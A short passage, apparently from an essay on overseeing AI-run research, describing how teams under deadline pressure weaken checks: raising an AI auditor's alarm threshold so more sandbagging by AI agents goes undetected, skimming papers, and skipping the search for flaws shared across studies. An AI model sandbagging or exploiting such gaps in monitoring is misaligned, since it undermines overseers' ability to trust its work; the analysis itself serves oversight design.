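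People would also read less at the same time. A team could keep its AI auditor running but raise the threshold for an alarm, cutting follow-up from 38 hours to ten. The team could still truthfully report that an auditor had examined all 2,000 transcripts, although more of the sandbagging would go undetected. Reviewers might also read only the winning methods' frozen papers, or just their abstracts.

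Under deadline pressure, a team would probably drop the search for a flaw shared by several studies before any of the other checks. The search isn't part of any single experiment, so no agent is waiting for the result and no software stops if it is skipped. It also has no clear end, because a reviewer who finds no shared flaw after two days can't tell whether a third day would be worthwhile. Unless someone has scheduled time for the search and has the authority to protect that time, the team will assume that approving ten studies individually is enough.
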